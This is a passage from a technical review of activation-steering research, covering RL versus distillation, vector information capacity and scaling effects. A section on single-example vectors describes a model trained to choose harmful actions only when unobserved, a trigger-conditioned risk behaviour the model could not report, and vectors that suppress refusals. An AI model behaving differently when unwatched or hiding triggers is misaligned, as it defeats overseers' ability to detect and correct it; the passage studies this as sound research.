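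The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose to the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained counterpart's at k = 128. In one training run, accuracy on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

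The accuracies on individual problems explain how both can happen. Training raised accuracy to close to 100% on many problems that the model sometimes solved, but lowered it to zero on some that the model rarely solved. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, the base model also solved nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had solved 25 GSM8K problems in fewer than 5% of its samples, and for 24 of them at least one sample contained valid reasoning. The same was true of five out of six AIME 2024 problems, not counting one ambiguous case. They found the same pattern on programming problems, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

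However, *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters trained by reinforcement learning kept a clear lead over their starting models up to k = 16, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model narrowed. Sixteen samples are too few to show whether the starting models would eventually catch up, because the base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments often needed more.

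*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raises pass@256 above that of Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. Its method finds problems near or beyond the base model's limit, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new reasoning reliable. The teacher therefore supplied some of the reasoning. Yue and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning alone would raise pass@256 above the base model's if it ran for much longer.

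They did find that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written reasoning, goes beyond the base model. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored clearly higher than its base model at every k they tested.

This gives Sinii and colleagues' conclusion some support that does not rely on their assumption. If base models can already solve most of the problems they solve reliably after reinforcement learning, then steering vectors that match reinforcement learning need not have added much. The support is indirect because Sinii and colleagues report average accuracy. A direct test would check whether the base model, given hundreds of samples, solves each problem the steered model solves at least once.

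### Letting a thinking model choose the vectors

Venhoff and colleagues took a thinking model and its base model and tried to reproduce the difference between them using a few vectors and a rule for when to use each. Their method has three stages.

1. **Sort the reasoning into categories.** The thinking model answers about 12,000 exam questions, which gives 430,000 sentences of reasoning. A very small sparse autoencoder, with 5 to 15 features in the versions they finally used, sorts the sentences by their average activations. Another language model then names each category. Examples are "Problem Decomposition", "Numeric Computation" and "Answer Declarations".
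2. **Train one vector per category in the base model.** The base model reads the thinking model's answers to other questions. Wherever its most likely next token differs from the one the thinking model wrote, the autoencoder assigns a category to that position. Training adjusts the category's vector so that the base model predicts the thinking model's token. A small network, trained at the same time, sets the strength of the vector at each position.
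3. **Generate text with both models.** The base model writes the answer while the thinking model reads along. If both predict the same next token, the base model continues without steering. If they disagree, the thinking model's activations select a category, and the base model receives that category's vector.

For example, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B for the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for all x from 0 to 1. Without steering, the base model got it wrong. With about 12% of its tokens steered, it first arrived at 1, then wrote that this "seems to be an underestimation", tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and gave the correct answer, 17. The trained vectors made a base model backtrack, which Ward and colleagues' contrastive vectors had never done.

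The main measure is the gap recovered, which is the share of the accuracy difference between the base and thinking models that steering closes. Venhoff and colleagues tested nine model pairs on GSM8K, MATH500 (500 test problems from MATH) and another 1,000 problems from MATH. The first three columns of numbers give percent accuracy on MATH500, and the last column gives the average gap recovered across the three tests.

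| Thinking model's training | Base model | Base | Steered | Thinking | Gap recovered, MATH500 | Gap recovered, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 | 95% | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 83% | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 50% | 62% |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% | 68% |
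| Distillation | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 6% | −2% |
| Distillation | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 | 1% | −3% |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-14B | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18% | 19% |
| Distillation | Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% | 20% |
| Both | Qwen2.5-32B | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14% | 20% |

On average, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for the others. The 11% seems to include the model trained with both reinforcement learning and distillation, since the four purely distilled pairs average about 8%.

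They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. Yue and colleagues similarly found that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve, while reinforcement learning mostly does not. The agreement is more convincing because the two groups used very different methods.

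### Why distilled models are harder to match

On MATH500, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter thinking model scored 93.4%, while the one trained by reinforcement learning scored 58.6%. Venhoff and colleagues argue that the difference in recovery must come from the vectors because the two kinds of thinking model perform about equally well at similar sizes, but these scores show that they don't at small sizes. The vectors had a much larger gap to close in the distilled pair, which also had a different base model, already specialised in mathematics.

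The comparison at 32 billion parameters is fairer, because the base model is the same and the thinking models score almost equally. Steering reached 81.8% with the model trained by reinforcement learning and 66.4% with the distilled one. The difference is real, but its cause is less clear. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have failed to find good vectors for the distilled models.

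The choice of categories may also have contributed to the low recovery in the distilled 14-billion-parameter pair. More than 99% of the steering in this pair came from two categories, one for restating the problem and one for remarks about the reasoning itself, and the vector for numerical computation was almost never active. The low recovery is therefore only weak evidence that the base model lacked the reasoning steps.

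### Recovery in small and large models

In the distilled pairs, steering recovered nothing at 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and roughly 19% at 14 and 32 billion. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models can already perform more of the reasoning steps that distillation teaches. That is plausible, but the trend comes from only four pairs, and size is not the only difference between them. Of the two smallest, one starts from the mathematics model and the other uses the only Llama model in the study.

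For the models trained by reinforcement learning, recovery on MATH500 instead fell from 95% at 0.5 billion parameters to 50% at 7 billion, then rose to 60% at 32 billion. The vectors' gain was larger in the largest model than in the smallest, at 21 percentage points compared with 9, but recovery was lower because the gap between the base and thinking models had grown more, from 9 points to 35. On the easier GSM8K problems, recovery fell from 83% at 0.5 billion parameters to 71% at 1.5 billion, then rose to 88% at 7 billion and 94% at 32 billion.

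The base models' scores are another reason for doubt about the larger pairs. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 scores 63.9% at 7 billion parameters, 63.4% at 14 billion and about 61% at 32 billion. On GSM8K, it scores 77.3% at 14 billion and about 69.5% at 32 billion. The test probably does not bring out what the largest model can do, since that model is unlikely to be the weakest at mathematics.

The prompts are a likely reason. With or without steering, the base model was asked only to answer the question, while the thinking model was also told to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues chose the bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. But part of the gap may then reflect the prompt, and the vectors may partly substitute for the missing instruction. A base model with a worked example in its prompt would be a better baseline for the performance reading, and hundreds of samples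 from it would be better still.

### What the thinking model contributes

A more basic objection to treating these results as evidence about the base model is that the thinking model may be passing on information about the problem. This is possible because the thinking model processes every token of the answer and determines when to steer and which vector to use.

Venhoff and colleagues reply that a handful of vectors, used on 5 to 12% of the tokens in the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, carry too little information to produce correct answers. That does not follow from these figures. If the thinking model steers 10% of the tokens in a 300-token answer, each with one of 15 vectors, its choices of which tokens to steer and which vectors to use could carry up to about 260 bits. Many GSM8K answers are whole numbers below 1,000, which take only about 10 bits to specify.

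The choices are unlikely to encode the answer in this way, because training never taught the two models such a code. A simpler possibility is that the thinking model catches the base model's mistakes. If the base model is about to write a wrong number, the thinking model will often predict a different token there, and the vector may push the base model towards its second choice.

The researchers ran control experiments that help to judge this. They used the pairs trained by reinforcement learning at 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and averaged the gap recovered over GSM8K and MATH500.

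| Version | 1.5B and 32B models |
|---|---|
| Full method | about 77% in both |
| Random choice of category | 20% to 28% |
| Random vectors of the same length | −28% and −13% |
| Random vectors and random categories | −8% and −1% |
| Random positions | −8% and 28% |

The vectors' directions clearly matter, because adding random vectors at the right moments made the base model worse. Catching mistakes therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But choosing the positions at random removed all of the gain in the smaller model and almost two thirds of it in the larger one, so most of the benefit depends on timing, which comes from the thinking model. These controls can't show whether that timing reflects when to use a kind of reasoning or when the base model is about to make a mistake.

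Sinii and colleagues' vectors avoid this problem because they don't require running a second model. With them, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 73.8% on GSM8K and 51.4% on MATH, compared with 68.1% and 55.2% using Venhoff and colleagues' method. The scoring differs, but the results are close enough to suggest that a model of this size does not need a second model to guide it while it writes. Neither group offers a similar check for the 32-billion-parameter models. One possible check would be to use the base model's own activations to determine when to apply each vector.

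### Constant vectors in image and video models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to improve image generators, for example at writing requested words in a picture or showing the right number of objects. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, found that most of these improvements do not need a different change for every prompt.

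A diffusion transformer starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, guided by the prompt. The researchers froze such a model and added constant vectors to the output of each layer. The vectors could differ between layers and between early and late steps, but not between prompts. The researchers trained the vectors so that the frozen model would copy the output of a version that other developers had already trained by reinforcement learning. For the image model SD3.5-M, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers, compared with 18.8 million in the LoRA of the reinforcement-learned version.

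Across six image models, the vectors recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. In two video models, they recovered 89.8% and 111.9%. Vectors trained from scratch by reinforcement learning slightly exceeded the original improvement, reaching 104.6% of it for writing text and 103.6% for matching people's preferences.

As in language models, a simple average of activation differences did much worse than trained vectors. On writing text, the average recovered 21.5% of the improvement, while the trained vectors recovered 94.4%.

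The frozen model turns the same vector into a different change for each prompt, largely through attention. In SD3.5-M, the parts of the image attend both to each other and to the words of the prompt. Suppose a vector shifts the keys of all the words by δ and leaves the keys of the image alone. For a part of the image with query q, the odds of attending to the words rather than the image change by the factor

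exp(q · δ / √d)

where d is the length of q. This factor depends on q, so it varies across the image and between prompts. If the vector shifted all the keys equally, it would cancel. One of the video models works that way, because its image attends to the words in a separate step, and there a constant added to the input of the keys alone recovered none of the gain.

To confirm this route in SD3.5-M, Meral and colleagues replaced the information passing from the prompt to the image with the base model's version. This left only 20.5% of the vectors' gain in writing text and 26.4% of the gain in the model trained by reinforcement learning, so the vectors and the training seem to work in much the same way.

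They also looked at prompts the base model rarely gets right. For 146 prompts about the objects in a picture, the base model had failed from three random starting points. From a fourth, it succeeded 14.9% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this rate by 64.1 percentage points, and the vectors recovered 97.7% of that increase. But the base model's successes from the fourth starting point show that it could already answer at least some of these prompts correctly.

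Meral and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mainly steers a model towards what it can already compute. As with Sinii and colleagues' results, this does not follow just because constant vectors are enough, since vectors can also supply information the model lacks. Another of their experiments used versions of SD3.5-M fine-tuned to draw six fictional people whom the base model could not draw. Constant vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, though a LoRA of the same size recovered more. The base model could already draw faces but could not have known these ones, so the vectors must have supplied what makes each person recognisable.

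## Information that a trained vector brings in from outside

The fictional faces show that a vector can supply something an image model lacks. A vector can also supply almost all of the information in a language model's output. An experimenter can train a vector on a passage the model has never seen and make the frozen model write it out word for word. Because the vector encodes the passage, it seems wrong to describe the result as amplifying something the model could already express.

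### One vector for each sentence

*Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?* (2019) reported that a recurrent language model, an older design, could reproduce nearly any sentence when given a single vector fitted to that sentence. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, did the same with the 117-million-parameter GPT-2, a transformer whose residual stream has 768 coordinates. For each sentence, they started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent until the frozen model gave the sentence a high probability. They then gave the model only a start-of-text marker, added the vector, and took the most likely token at each step.

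The sentences were 5 to 128 words long, with 64 each from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia. The table gives the average BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with the target. An exact copy scores 100.

| Where they added the vector | At every token | At the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding, before layer 1 | 34.0 | not given |
| After attention in layer 6 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
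| After the MLP in layer 7 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Readout | 6.7 | not given |

A vector added at the readout changes a given token's logit by the same amount at every step, so it cannot determine a sentence word by word. When the same vector is added in the middle layers, it combines with a residual stream that changes with every word, and the later layers turn each combination into a different next word. Adding the vector only at the first token also works, because later positions can attend back to that token.

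Subramani and colleagues also tried text unlike anything in the training data. They shuffled the words of the book sentences and made "gibberish" by drawing tokens at random from the vocabulary. Scores were highest for the real sentences, lower for the shuffled ones and lowest for gibberish. For an earlier version of the experiment, *Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani and Suresh, 2020) reported an average BLEU score of 98.4 on real sentences and an error five times as large on gibberish, which implies a score of roughly 92.

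GPT-2's knowledge of English helps, but a vector can make the model produce most of a random string without it. This is hard to reconcile with Subramani and colleagues' starting hypothesis that the information needed to generate a sentence "is already encoded within the model". The random strings did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2, and gradient descent put them into the vector.

### How much a vector can hold

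A vector with d coordinates, each stored in b bits, holds d × b bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most log₂V bits. The longest arbitrary text that one vector can specify therefore has about

L = d × b / log₂V

tokens. GPT-2's 768 coordinates at 16 bits each hold 12,288 bits, and a token from its vocabulary of 50,257 costs at most 15.6 bits, so the ceiling is about 790 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, which hold 65,536 bits. Its larger vocabulary raises the cost of a token to 17 bits, and the ceiling is about 3,860 tokens.

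The sentences in the GPT-2 experiment were well within this limit. Subramani and colleagues estimate that a 128-word sentence takes 896 bytes to store as plain text and 1,536 bytes as a vector.

In practice, models can use only a fraction of a vector's capacity. Fort (*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, 2023) added a trained vector to the activations just after the embedding layer to try to make models continue with randomly chosen tokens. One position's worth of activations could dictate about 36 tokens in Pythia-160M, which has the same width as the small GPT-2, and about 128 in Pythia-1.4B. Across five Pythia models, it took 15 to 25 bits of the vector to control one bit of the output.

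Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, got much longer texts out of larger models. They trained a single vector for each text for up to 5,000 steps to find the longest texts that a frozen model could reproduce with at least 99% of tokens correct. The texts were old books, fan fiction published after the models' release, and words drawn at random from a list of 100,000.

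| Model | Books, tokens | New fan fiction, tokens | Random words, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 96 | 96 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 |

Their vector is an input embedding rather than a steering vector in the usual sense. It takes the place of a token at the start of the text, and the model attends to it from every later position. The results therefore show how much information a frozen model can extract from one input vector, but not how much a vector added in a middle layer can carry. Subramani and colleagues compared the two methods in GPT-2 on sentences from books, and a single input vector reached a BLEU score of only 81.7. Even fifty input vectors did slightly worse than one vector added inside the model.

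The fan fiction scores rule out the possibility that the models were recalling texts from training. Comparing books with random words separates the vector's contribution from the model's more clearly. Kuratov and colleagues measured how much each vector reduced the model's total uncertainty about a text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was only 7% smaller for random words than for books, so the vector supplied about the same amount of information for both. The book texts could be twice as long as the random ones because the model could predict much of their wording itself.

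These capacities also depend on how researchers measure them. In a similar test in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues found that each extra input vector added about 45 tokens to Llama-3.2-1B's capacity. Kuratov and colleagues fitted 7,168 tokens into 16 vectors for the same model, or 448 per vector. The difference probably comes from which texts they chose and how they trained the vectors, so a low measured capacity may only mean that the search for a vector was poor.

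### Reciting a text and having a skill

A model that recites a passage has not gained a skill. If a vector gave the model a skill, the steered model should also do well on inputs that were not used to train the vector.

Storing answers one by one uses up a vector's capacity. Fort trained single vectors to produce a different target after each of several contexts, and the maximum length of each target was inversely proportional to the number of contexts, so with eight contexts each target could be about an eighth as long as with one. A vector that works on hundreds of new inputs after training on one example therefore cannot be storing their answers.

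In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, Dunefsky (2025) steered a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions in role-play scenarios only when the scenario implied that nobody was watching. Dunefsky trained each vector on a single scenario in which the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action in 93% of the scenarios where it had behaved well, and subtracting it made the model choose the harmless action in 83% of the scenarios where it had misbehaved.

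Very little of the harmful behaviour can have come from outside. The model had to choose between two options, so the training target conveyed one bit, and the scenario contained no instructions for the others. Earlier fine-tuning had put the behaviour into the weights, and the vector, although trained, elicited it.

Not every example gives a vector that generalises. When Dunefsky trained 24 vectors to stop a small chat model from refusing requests, a few worked on most new requests and the rest were much less effective. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) reports that a vector trained on a single example gives consistent gains on unseen inputs in models that process both images and text, but its method first searches a large dataset for an informative example, which also brings in outside information.

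Vectors trained on slightly more data can change what a model reports about itself. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness*, started with 288 questions that each offer a risky and a safe option, such as a post that will get either 1,000 likes or none and a post that is certain to get 100. They used 80% of the questions to fine-tune one version of Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option and another to choose the safe one. A LoRA on layer 22 alone learned to add nearly the same vector at every token. In the safe version, this vector pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "reduction".

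They then trained a vector directly at the same layer, and it did better than the LoRA on the held-out questions. The follow-up, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that using such a vector to steer the model to take risks also made it describe itself as a risk-taker when asked about its own attitude to risk, which the training never mentioned.

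The vector probably shifts a general concept of risk that affects both the model's choices and its self-descriptions, which is a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. When Engels and colleagues reworded the questions to leave out "you", the effect hardly changed. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) gives further evidence that a simple change is enough. A LoRA that could only add multiples of one vector, in one layer, did about as well as a much larger LoRA across all layers, with a small gap on a word game.

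### Short messages that generalise

A trained vector that generalises to new questions is not just storing answers. It may still bring in information from outside the model, because a small amount of information can affect the answers to many questions.

Wang and colleagues gave a real city a code name, such as "City 12345", and trained Gemma 3 12B on the city's distance and direction from other cities. In the steering version, they froze the model and trained a vector that they added only at the code name. The steered model could then name the city and answer other factual questions about it. They also trained vectors for code-named functions such as f(x) = 3x + 2, using only inputs and outputs, and the steered model could then describe the function in words and in code. The vectors did as well as LoRA or better on these tests, though for Tokyo only vectors in layers 14 to 16 had much success.

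Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the city or function and that training finds a vector pointing to it. This is plausible, because picking one city out of 10,000 takes only about 13 bits, while the facts about Tokyo take far more bits and must come from the weights. But the vectors looked less like a single stored representation than we would expect if this were right. Training runs with different random seeds gave quite different vectors, and none closely resembled the difference between the activations for the real name and the code name.

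The vector did add one fact that the model could not already have contained, that "City 12345" means Tokyo. The letter cipher that Gröger and colleagues tested is similar. An arbitrary substitution for all 26 letters takes about 88 bits to specify, which fits easily in a vector, and it then applies to any text.

Engels and colleagues found an even clearer case of a new rule. They trained a constant vector to make the model choose risky options when a trigger appeared in the prompt and safe options otherwise. The model's choices depended on the trigger even though they added the vector at the last token every time. In the follow-up, accuracy on new examples was close to 100%. The effect disappeared when they replaced the last token's attention queries with those of the unsteered model. The vector probably makes the last token attend to the trigger, which is mathematically possible given how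 attention is computed.

The model already had concepts of risk and safety, but the link between risk and this trigger came from the training data. Although the steered model could describe its general preference for risk, it could not report that it had a trigger.

### The decoder was already there

A defender of the claim can reply that GPT-2's frozen layers turn the vector's 768 numbers into a sentence. Those layers could already write fluent text before anyone trained the vector.

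There is good evidence that the frozen layers matter. GPT-2 copied real sentences better than random strings, and vectors at the readout, with no layers left to process them, failed. Kuratov and colleagues also compared several models of about one billion parameters, all with 2,048 coordinates. The longest text a model reproduced from a vector ranged from 128 tokens in OPT-1.3B to 512 in Llama-3.2-1B, so the weights determine how much of a vector a model can use.

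But a decoder does not have to contain the messages it decodes. The theorems on random networks show that even a network that has learned nothing can carry out a function specified by a suitable prompt or set of biases. Whether the reply saves the claim depends on what "can already express" means.

The weights reading survives, as it always does, because the weights stay the same.

The representation reading holds for the individual words but not for the sequence. Llama-3.1-8B encodes each of the random words, but it has no reason to encode a particular sequence of hundreds of them. If a sequence counted as already present because some point in activation space produces it, the model would already contain almost every possible short text, including every false statement and every password. Most sufficiently long texts have no such point. Meyer and colleagues show that beyond a certain length,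 the share of texts that any input vector can produce falls exponentially.

Whether the output reading holds depends on which prompts we allow. For a typical string of 64 random GPT-2 tokens, the chance that the unsteered model writes it unprompted is about 1 in 10^300. But a capable chat model will repeat the string if a prompt includes it and asks for a copy. If we count such prompts, the output reading holds, but only because the prompt supplies the same information as the vector. To test whether the model already had the information, we have to exclude prompts that supply it.

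The same applies to the performance reading. Suppose the task is to state a 20-digit code that the model has never seen. An unsteered model would need around 10^20 guesses, but a trained vector can make it succeed by adding knowledge of the code, without adding any skill. For the cities and the risky choices, however, a one-line prompt such as "City 12345 is Tokyo" or "prefer the risky option" would probably work as well as the vector. These results are therefore compatible with the performance reading if the prompt may contain the same few bits of information as the vector.

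### Where the vector comes from

Turner and colleagues distinguished steering vectors computed from pairs of prompts, like their own, from vectors found by gradient search, like those of Subramani and colleagues. The distinction matters for the claim that steering only amplifies what a model can already express, because how a vector is made limits what information it can bring in from outside the model.

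| How researchers make the vector | What can come from outside |
|---|---|
| Subtract the model's activations on two short prompts | The content of the prompts |
| Train it to change later activations, without a target | Almost nothing, apart from the choice of which vector to keep |
| Train it on one example with two options | About one bit, plus the content of the example |
| Train it by reinforcement learning on right or wrong answers | At most one bit per sampled answer |
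| Train it to reproduce a text or another model's output | Anything in that text or output, up to the vector's capacity |

Even a vector taken from the model's own activations can contain outside information. If one prompt in a pair contains a secret code, its activations will partly reflect that code, and so may the difference between the two prompts' activations. Averaging over many pairs still leaves what the examples have in common, which may be something the model did not know, such as the rule of an unfamiliar task.

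The claim that steering only amplifies what a model is already able to express is strongest for contrastive vectors made from ordinary prompts, because both the activations and the later computation come from the model. It is weaker for vectors trained on rewards, because these vectors can accumulate information over many thousands of answers. It is false for vectors trained on text or answers that the model lacks, unless "already able to express" means only that the model can interpret the information in the vector.

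We cannot tell from a vector's origin whether it can create a new combination of existing mechanisms. The vector (0, 0, 1) contained almost no information, yet it switched the small network from OR to XOR, which the network had never computed before.

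## How the effect of steering changes with model size

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far smaller than frontier systems. Studies that compare sizes often mix two questions: whether a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request, is easier to steer in a larger model, and whether more behaviours respond to steering at all. A larger model could need stronger steering for each behaviour and still have more behaviours that respond.

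If steering only amplifies what a model can already express, the number of behaviours a steering vector can bring out should grow with model size, because larger models can do more, and should stop growing when the models' own abilities stop growing. A vector that made a small model do something only larger models can do unaided would be evidence against this view.

The claim that steering only amplifies what a model can already express predicts very little about how easy larger models are to steer. It implies that rarer behaviours need stronger steering, but a behaviour can become rarer or more common as models grow. Finding that larger models are harder or easier to steer therefore wouldn't settle whether the claim is true.

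Base rates can also make two equally steerable models look different. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of refusing by 2 in both. A model that refuses half of all requests will now refuse 88% of them, a gain of 38 percentage points. A model that already refuses 95% will refuse 99.3%, a gain of about 4 points. The second model will look much harder to steer if we compare changes in probability.

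### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models towards and away from refusing dangerous requests. Each request came with two labelled answers, a refusal and a helpful reply. For each layer, they made a contrastive vector pointing towards refusal. They added or subtracted these vectors one layer at a time, at every token position, and recorded how much the probability of choosing the refusal changed.

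The largest change at any layer shrank as the models grew. Ali and colleagues summarise the decline with the formula

y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The curve falls from 0.21 at 7 billion parameters to 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so nearly all of the decline comes between the two smaller models.

The formula itself deserves little weight. It has three adjustable numbers and was fitted to only three models, so it would fit many other sets of three decreasing values just as well. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it predicts a change in probability of 1.66, but a probability cannot change by more than 1.

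The layer sweep by Ali and colleagues gives some reason to doubt their suggestion that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it enters. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each model, which leaves about 19 later layers in the smallest model and 48 in the largest. If those later layers were the problem, steering the largest model with only 19 layers left should have worked about as well as steering the smallest. The sweep included steering that late, and it did no better than steering at the 40% point. Late steering may have done worse for another reason, such as coming after the layers that determine whether the model refuses, so the argument is not conclusive.

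Two simpler explanations are also possible. Ali and colleagues did not scale the vector to the length of the residual stream in each model, so the steering may have been proportionally weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model. The models may also have started from different rates of refusal, and a model that starts closer to a limit has less room to change. At all three sizes, subtracting the vector had a larger effect than adding it, which Ali and colleagues think is because chat training had already moved the models close to the maximum rate of refusal.

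All three models could already both refuse and comply, so this experiment concerns only how easy one behaviour is to push.

### How many concepts respond

The Pythia models are well suited to studying the effect of model size because EleutherAI trained every size on the same data. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa tested 23 of the two-answer concept families, such as "Europe" and "Asia", on five Pythia models.

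| | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts counted as steerable | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Average accessibility score | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Average rise in probability from steering | 0.011 | 0.038 | 0.022 | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| Rank correlation of score and steering effect | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The number of steerable concepts rises from 5 to 9 as models get larger, then levels off at 2.8 billion parameters. This looks like what we would expect if steering only amplifies what a model can already express.

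However, Billa counts a concept as steerable if its accessibility score, which comes from the logit lens, exceeds 0.1 at some layer, whether or not a vector worked. Since the score closely follows the model's own accuracy, the increase from 5 to 9 may mostly mean that larger models complete more of the prompts correctly. The score also predicts steering poorly in the smallest model, where the correlation is 0.42.

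The measured effect does not grow steadily with model size. Billa notes that the average rise in probability was about 3.4 times as large in the largest model as in the smallest. But all of that increase came between 160 and 410 million parameters, and the effect was slightly larger in the 410-million-parameter model than in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Billa used each difference vector at its original length, so the steering may not have been equally strong in each model.

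Steerability probably depends more on what a model has learned than on its parameter count. Most of the writing systems that Gröger and colleagues tested became steerable during the training of a single model of fixed size. Larger models usually also train on more text, so comparing released models cannot separate the effects of size and learning as well as using Pythia can.

### Differences between model families

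A peculiarity of one model family can easily look like an effect of size when only a few models are compared. *Steering off Course* (Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers studied two ways of compressing worked examples into a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads while the model reads examples of a task, and the researchers add it to the residual stream. A task vector is the residual stream from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the residual stream on a new prompt. They tried both on 11 simple tasks, such as giving an antonym, naming a country's capital or translating a word. For each task, they compared the steered model's accuracy without examples to the unsteered model's accuracy with five examples.

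The table gives the share of model and task combinations in which the vector reached at least half, or at least 90%, of the five-example accuracy.

| Method | At least half | At least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, standard settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 35% |

Researchers tried both methods at every layer, and for function vectors they also varied the number of attention heads and the steering strength. This search over function-vector settings more than doubled the share that reached 90%. At the standard settings, many of the differences between models would have reflected how well those settings suited each model.

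Even after the search, function vectors showed almost no consistent pattern across models. Task vectors worked more consistently in larger models, and reasonably well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters. This may be partly because a task vector replaces the residual stream with activations the same model produced, so nobody has to choose a strength.

Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues examined whether the models' designs, including the number of layers and attention heads and the vocabulary size, explained the variation. They found no clear pattern, although Gemma 2 9B, a distilled model, behaved unusually. They did not test contrastive vectors, so their results do not directly confirm or contradict the decline in Llama 2, but the results do suggest that three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

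### False facts in larger Gemma models

A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes a case in which larger models could not be steered at all. The author had Claude try to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes give an answer other than "falcon", the correct one, to the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" at the end of a sentence about what a caracara is. At each steering strength, the experiment measured how many answers contained "owl" and how well the steered model did on five simple Python problems.

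The smaller models had a range of steering strengths at which they gave the wrong answer but could still write code, while the larger ones had no such range because they became incoherent before they said "owl". The author repeated the test on the three smaller models with two more questions, using vectors for Sydney against Canberra and Venus against Mercury. The usable range again narrowed as model size increased.

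In the comments, the author suggested that larger models recall facts through more redundant mechanisms spread over more layers, so a single vector cannot easily override them. Readers objected that a vector from one pair of words is the simplest form of steering, and that larger models may just need better vectors. One reader had tested a different steering method on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters and seen no clear limit. The author agreed that the experiment was only a warning sign, and that false facts may be unusually hard to steer towards.

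Base rates may explain much of the result. A model that is unsure what a caracara is might say "owl" 5% of the time, and a push of 2.9 nats would raise that to 50%. If a model knows the bird well, it might say "owl" once in 100,000 answers, and reaching 50% would take a push of 11.5 nats. The vector also contrasted "owl" with "hawk", so it would not necessarily lower the probability of "falcon", the answer that "owl" had to overtake.

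If this explanation is right, the larger models are harder to steer because the false answer is rarer, which fits the amplification claim. The experiment gives no reason to think that larger models have fewer steerable behaviours. It used only a handful of questions, which the larger models are likely to know the answers to, and its five coding problems give only a rough measure of damage. Some larger models also return to the right answer partway through a steered reply, which would reduce the measured effect further.

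### An audit of 17 models

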